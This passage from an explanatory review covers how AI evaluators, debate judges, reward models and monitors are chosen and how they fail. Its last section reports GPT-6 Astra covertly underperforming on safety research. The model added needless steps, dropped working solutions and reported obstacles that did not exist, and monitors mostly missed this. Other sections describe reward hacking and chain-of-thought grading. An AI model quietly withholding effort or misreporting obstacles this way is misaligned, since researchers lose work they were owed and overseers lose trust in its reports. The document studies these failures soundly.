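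Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and neither condition held in the two pairings without a gain, so the study can't show which matters more. Where the critic helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added nothing.

### Debate during training

In the mathematics experiment described earlier, a policy learned to exploit a smaller judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% before falling. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also trained the policy to act as a critic of its own solutions, rewarding it for persuading the judge that those solutions were wrong. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7%, which closed nearly half of the gap to training with an answer key. More importantly, it stayed near that peak, so a developer wouldn't need to know when to stop training.

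When the researchers weakened the judge by restricting its reasoning, a critic still helped, and letting the solver reply helped further. With the reply, the weakened judge trained a policy almost as accurate as the one the ordinary judge trained with a single critique. Both sides saw the same problem, so the stronger model's arguments partly made up for the judge's lack of skill.

A skilled critic could also mislead the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right, so the researchers limited it to 50 to 150 words. In another test, they used the answer key to reward the critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict. The critic learned to do this only slowly, although the same model readily learned to classify solutions correctly on its own. The judge therefore benefited from only part of what the critic could work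 out.

*TraceForge* (2026) reports a failure in a different kind of contest, where a critic learned to distinguish genuine reasoning from a generator's imitations. A critic smaller than the generator did well on held-out examples but relied on shortcuts and gave the generator nothing to learn from. The developers concluded that a smaller model cannot judge a larger one, and made the critic at least as large as the generator. One failed critic doesn't justify such a general conclusion, especially as the judge in the mathematics experiment was smaller than its policy and still improved it.

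### People and AI models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compares people and AI models as judges of debates. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the opposing statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards. The researchers collected 507 human decisions across five experiments and tested eight AI models as judges.

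| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| People without expertise | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. When a single model argued for one answer and the judge could ask questions, people did no better afterwards (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

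The human result is weaker than the title suggests. The percentages are consistent with 38 correct answers out of 92 at first and 53 afterward. About half the participants were chosen because they held a false general belief about the topic, and the group started below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the gain could have come from people becoming unsure and guessing, since 53 out of 92 is within the range that guessing would produce. On the other hand, people who heard only one side didn't improve, although they started from a higher level.

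The title also understates what the AI judges did. In a second version, the researchers instructed them to hold a true or false general belief about each topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear change. The researchers told the judges both to keep to their assigned perspective and to revise it for strong reasons, so this version partly tests how a model handles conflicting instructions.

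### Missing information or missing skill

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Their results fit this, since the human judges knew little about the topics, while most of the AI judges already knew the answers and had little room to improve. The suggestion also fits the large gains when only the debaters could read a story, and the small gains in 2024 when judges and debaters had the same information.

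Unequal information doesn't fully explain when debate helps, though. Three of the five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested gained substantially with equal information, as did the policy in the mathematics experiment, while Gemma 7B gained nothing from debate even when it lacked the article. A better account is that debate helps when the debaters provide something the judge couldn't have found or worked out alone but can use once it is pointed out. Examples include a quotation from a story the judge can't see and an input that makes a program fail. A judge who has the program can test such an input but might never have found it, which makes it usable information in Xu and colleagues' sense.

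Existing studies differ in models, tasks and baselines, so comparing them can't show how much debate helps a judge by supplying missing information and how much by making up for missing skill. A direct test would use one set of questions about documents, the same debaters throughout, and two judges, one as able as the debaters and one much weaker. Each judge would answer with and without the document, and with and without a debate. If debate mainly supplies missing information, it should stop helping both judges once they have the document. If it also makes up for missing skill, it should still help the weaker judge.

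Researchers could also give some judges only the debaters' quotations, without the arguments. If these judges did as well as those who read the whole debate, the debaters would be helping mainly by finding relevant passages. To isolate the effect of the critic's skill, researchers could vary it while keeping the judge and the information fixed, whereas Elasky and colleagues changed the critic's ability and the judge together. To test whether people and AI models really differ as judges, researchers could give both the same debates about events too recent to be in the models' training data, so that neither group knew the answers beforehand.

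These comparisons would need to cover policy training as well as fixed answers, because the critic's main benefit in the mathematics experiment appeared only as the policy changed.

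## Systems in use: which evaluators developers choose

Developers can't wait for these experiments before choosing an evaluator. Some describe their choices in technical reports, and a few of these reports give the sizes of the policy and the evaluator, what information the evaluator was given, and why the developers chose it.

### Reward models from InstructGPT to Llama 2

In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, using an evaluator 29 times smaller than the policy. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe the system in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. About 40 contractors ranked outputs, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict their rankings. OpenAI then used the reward model's scores to train a policy with 175 billion parameters. It used a small reward model because this saved a lot of computation and because training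 a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable.

InstructGPT's reward model correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by contractors whose data it had not trained on. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a larger reward model had little room to do better on this measure. The policy also had little time to learn to exploit the evaluator's mistakes, since it trained on about 256,000 outputs, roughly a twentieth of the number in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. People preferred the final model to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, though some of that improvement came from imitating answers written by contractors.

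A larger evaluator may not help much if its labels are poor. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk from about 2024 by a former OpenAI researcher, describes experiments in which a small model labelled training data for a larger one. The larger model did noticeably better than the small one on a range of language tasks, but hardly any better at predicting which of two answers people would prefer. The speaker took this as some evidence that human feedback will stop working well once policies are more capable than the people rating them, but cautioned that people and small models are different kinds of supervisor.

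For Llama 2 in 2023, Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta instead started their reward models from the chat model, so that the evaluator would have the same information as the policy. They feared that a mismatch could lead the evaluator to favour invented facts. Suppose the policy has information showing that a quotation is fake, but the reward model has none about the supposed speaker. The reward model can only score how plausible the quotation sounds, so the policy may get a higher reward for inventing a quotation than for saying that it has none.

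Starting the reward model and the policy with the same knowledge is a practical version of Christiano's condition that the overseer should know everything the agent knows. It meets the condition only approximately, because the two models then train separately. They also start with the same misconceptions, which the reward model will not correct.

In addition to using the shared start, Touvron and colleagues collected new human comparisons with the latest version of the policy before each round of training, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on kinds of output it has not seen. They also compared the reward model's scores with those of a second reward model, trained on other public data, and saw no sign that the two were diverging.

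### A judge that reads the safety rules

By December 2024, OpenAI was giving a judge written rules. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues) describes the method, which trains reasoning models to follow a safety specification that sets out how to respond to different kinds of request.

The method has two stages. In the first, a model with the relevant part of the specification in its prompt writes reasoning and answers that refer to the rules, and a judge that also has the specification selects the good examples. The policy then learns to reproduce them without the specification in its prompt, so it has to recall the rules. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the policy answers new requests and a judge with access to the specification scores the answers.

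Suppose the rules forbid instructions for forging a parking permit but allow an explanation of how real permits work. A judge without the rules might reject both answers as suspicious or accept both as harmless. With the rules, it mainly has to recognize which kind of answer it is reading. The policy was trained on the same rules, so the judge's advantage is that it can consult the text, which makes it easier to catch a rule that the policy fails to recall or recalls incorrectly. Where the rules don't cover a case, the judge has to rely on its own opinion.

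In the second stage, OpenAI showed the judge the policy's answer but deliberately withheld the chain of thought, the reasoning that the policy writes before answering. If the judge scored the reasoning too, the policy might learn to write reasoning that looks good whether or not it reflects how the policy reached its answer. Developers want the reasoning to stay informative because they use it to monitor the finished model.

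### A verifier that trains on the policy's newest proofs

Proofs written in ordinary language are harder to score, because Lean can't check them directly and a correct final answer doesn't show that the argument is valid. Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025) trained an evaluator for such proofs and kept improving it as the policy improved.

They began with 17,503 competition problems. An existing DeepSeek model wrote proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them. A complete proof got 1, a generally sound proof with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. A model called the verifier then learned to list a proof's faults and give it a score. Leaving aside a check on the format, its reward was

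score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

For example, if the expert gave a proof 0 and the verifier gave it 0.5, the verifier earned a reward of 0.5. The verifier saw the problem, the proof and the scoring rules, but no reference solution, because Shao and colleagues ultimately want to judge proofs of open problems.

A verifier rewarded for scoring proofs correctly can earn full marks by giving a 0 to a proof that deserves it, even if the fault it describes doesn't exist. The researchers therefore had experts grade the verifier's written analyses, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. But because the verifier was trained to raise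 this grade, some of the increase could come from analyses that score well with the meta-verifier without being more accurate.

Next, the verifier's scores trained the policy, called the generator. When the researchers asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore also rewarded honest self-assessment:

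reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

The quality of the self-assessment depends on how closely the generator's score for its own proof matches the verifier's and on whether the faults it reports are real. A generator that writes a worthless proof and calls it perfect receives a reward of 0, while one that accurately describes the proof's faults receives 0.24. If the proof is scored 0.5, the reward is at most 0.50 for calling it perfect and 0.62 for assessing it accurately. A reward of 1 requires a complete proof that the generator recognizes as complete.

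As the generator improves, its remaining errors become subtler, so the verifier may miss them and experts need longer to label each proof. The last part of the method uses extra inference compute to label proofs automatically.

1. The verifier analyses the same proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a fault, also several times, and a majority of its checks decides whether the fault is real.
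3. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported fault survives, the proof gets 1. Unclear cases go to experts or out of the dataset.

The verifier then trains on the new labels. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but give no figure.

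This is a better use of repeated verdicts than a majority vote. In the earlier example, taking the majority of nine independent verdicts raised a judge's 60% chance of missing an error to 73%. If one confirmed report is enough to reject a proof, the error goes undetected only when all nine verdicts miss it, which happens 1% of the time (0.6⁹). The meta-verifier makes this rule workable, because without it one false alarm in nine would be enough to reject a good proof. The procedure can't catch an error that the verifier never detects, so such a proof gets full marks and the next verifier learns from that label.

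The procedure also assumes that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one. In a test of this assumption described in the OpenAI talk, people did better on average at judging computer programs when a model pointed out possible bugs, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Each round trained the verifier first, and the generator then started from the verifier's parameters. From the second round, the verifier started from a model trained to both verify and generate proofs, so the two shared a base model. The generator's prompt contained the scoring rules, so the verifier had no privileged information. The verifier's advantage came from being trained to judge proofs and, when labelling hard ones, from extra inference compute.

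The finished model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores. But they required a lot of computation after training. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses.

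### Programs where possible, language models elsewhere

Most models must handle many kinds of task, so their developers combine evaluators. DeepSeek used programs to grade the reasoning tasks in DeepSeek-R1's training because policies tend to exploit learned reward models in long runs, and retraining those models takes extra resources. It used reward models for helpfulness and safety, but added the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because longer training with them led to reward hacking.

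Alibaba's 2025 *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes three evaluators for general tasks. Programs check requirements such as format. A 72-billion-parameter model from the previous generation compares answers with a reference, partly because programs reject correct answers in an unexpected form. A reward model trained on human preferences scores answers to requests that have no reference. The largest policy has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion per token, so the 72-billion-parameter model is smaller in total but uses more computation per token.

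Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, had its model judge itself. In *Kimi K2*, also from 2025, the model compares pairs of its own answers to open-ended requests against a set of rubrics. The developers continually retrain the judge on tasks that programs can check, to keep its judgment from drifting. They acknowledge that the rubrics may favour answers that sound confident, even when the question calls for doubt.

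| System | Policy | Evaluator | What the evaluator could see | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 175 billion parameters | 6-billion-parameter reward model | Request and response | Cheaper, and more stable than a very large one |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Up to 70 billion | Reward models started from the chat model | Request and response | Should know what the policy knows |
| Deliberative alignment, 2024 | Not published | Judge of unpublished size | Safety specification and answer, but not the reasoning | Scoring the reasoning could make it deceptive |
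| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning tasks, 2025 | 671 billion, 37 billion per token | Programs | Answer keys and test cases | Policies exploit learned reward models |
| Qwen3, tasks with a reference, 2025 | Up to 235 billion, 22 billion per token | 72-billion-parameter judge | Reference answer | Programs reject some correct answers |
| Kimi K2, open-ended tasks, 2025 | About 1 trillion, 32 billion per token | The same model | Rubrics and a competing answer | Programs can't check these tasks |
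| DeepSeekMath-V2, 2025 | Size not given | Verifier built on the same base model | Problem, proof and scoring rules | Open problems have no reference solution |

Most developers in these 2025 reports use programs to grade whatever programs can check, and a language model with a reference answer or rubric to grade the rest. DeepSeek did the same in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, published that December, with a separate rubric for each general request. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 also mentions both checkable rewards and rewards from language models, but doesn't give the size of the policy or the evaluator.

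None of the evaluators in the table is described as much larger than its policy. One likely reason is that a developer's flagship is usually its largest model, so no larger evaluator is available. A smaller model could be trained with a larger evaluator, but the developer can also use the larger model as a teacher for the smaller one to imitate. Alibaba trained the smaller Qwen3 models mainly this way.

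### What the reports leave out

A successful model doesn't show that its evaluator was the best choice, or even a good one. The systems in the table differ in their base models, data, tasks and length of training, and their developers seldom train the same policy twice with only the evaluator changed. Shao and colleagues, for example, don't report results for a generator trained without the meta-verifier, or for one whose verifier stopped improving after the first round. Either might have done nearly as well. The controlled experiments on evaluator size include such comparisons, but for policies far smaller than these systems.

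Published reports are also a biased sample. Suppose ten developers each let a policy judge itself, seven runs collapse, and the other three produce good models. Readers would probably see only the three favourable reports. DeepSeek's remark about reward hacking in the last stage of R1's training is unusual because it describes what went wrong and how soon it happened.

Safety reports have revealed other faults, in which the evaluator had too much access. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally let evaluators score chains of thought during reinforcement learning, something deliberative alignment was designed to avoid. It published an investigation of whether this had made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Anthropic's risk report of August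 2026 discloses a similar problem. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi summarizes it as exposing the reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

### Monitors that missed quiet failures

A monitor is an evaluator that watches a model in use and flags bad behavior. The OpenAI talk describes reward models and monitors as two uses of the same judging ability. It argues that a monitor using its full ability could catch an agent of similar size if bad behavior is easier to detect than to produce. In November 2026, OpenAI reported a case in which its monitors mostly failed.

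OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra did oddly poor work on AI safety research. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. According to OpenAI's report, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the chain of thought in most of these sessions contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment. One project on model sabotage made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researchers switched to another model.

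OpenAI built pairs of programming tasks with technically identical code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one task looked like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. OpenAI used a hidden rubric to count the items each model completed. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the items when the task looked like safety research and 16% when it didn't. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

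OpenAI then removed different kinds of session to see what accounted for the 6-point gap.

| Sessions removed | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 points |
| Open refusals | 5 points |
| Also those with an explicit decision to withhold help secretly | 4.7 points |
| Also those with even a brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

A monitor that searched the reasoning for an explicit decision to withhold help would therefore have missed most of the problem. Flagging every ethical doubt would have caught more of it but raised many false alarms. In employees' everyday use, 7.9% of chains of thought on safety tasks contained such a doubt, about 32 times the share of safety requests in which the model explicitly decided to withhold help without saying so. Monitors that read activations might separate harmful doubts from harmless ones, but these results don't show whether they can.

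Better reading would not necessarily have solved the problem either, because a single session doesn't show what else the model could have done. The researchers found the gap because, unlike the monitors, they had the same work under another description. Detection was harder than the argument in the talk assumes, even though the model doesn't seem to have been strategically deceptive. OpenAI found no evidence of a plan to obstruct research and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Many of the tasks involved dangerous-sounding activities, such as training models to evade monitors.

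The evaluators used in training may have contributed to the gap, which was close to zero at the start of Astra's reinforcement learning and grew to 6 points. IT之家 reports that in certain tests, one of the training graders scored quiet withholding above both open refusal and full help. For example, if a grader gives a refusal 0.3 because it is unhelpful, full help 0.4 because it looks risky, and a plausible but incomplete attempt 0.6, a policy trained on these scores learns to do part of the work without disclosing that it left the rest out. OpenAI could not establish that the grader caused the behaviour, and it also found signs that a dataset used earlier in training contributed.

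OpenAI had already concluded, in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, that models of this class could evade monitors of their reasoning under adversarial conditions. That finding came largely from tests in which researchers instructed the model to evade the monitors. Nobody gave the model that instruction in the safety research sessions.

If monitors miss this much, developers need another reason to believe their models won't cause serious harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and argues separately that safeguards would probably limit the harm from misaligned behaviour. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this case in October 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk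 was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions. Examples left out of the public version made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If limited capability is the main reason for the low risk, the same monitors could become inadequate as the models improve.
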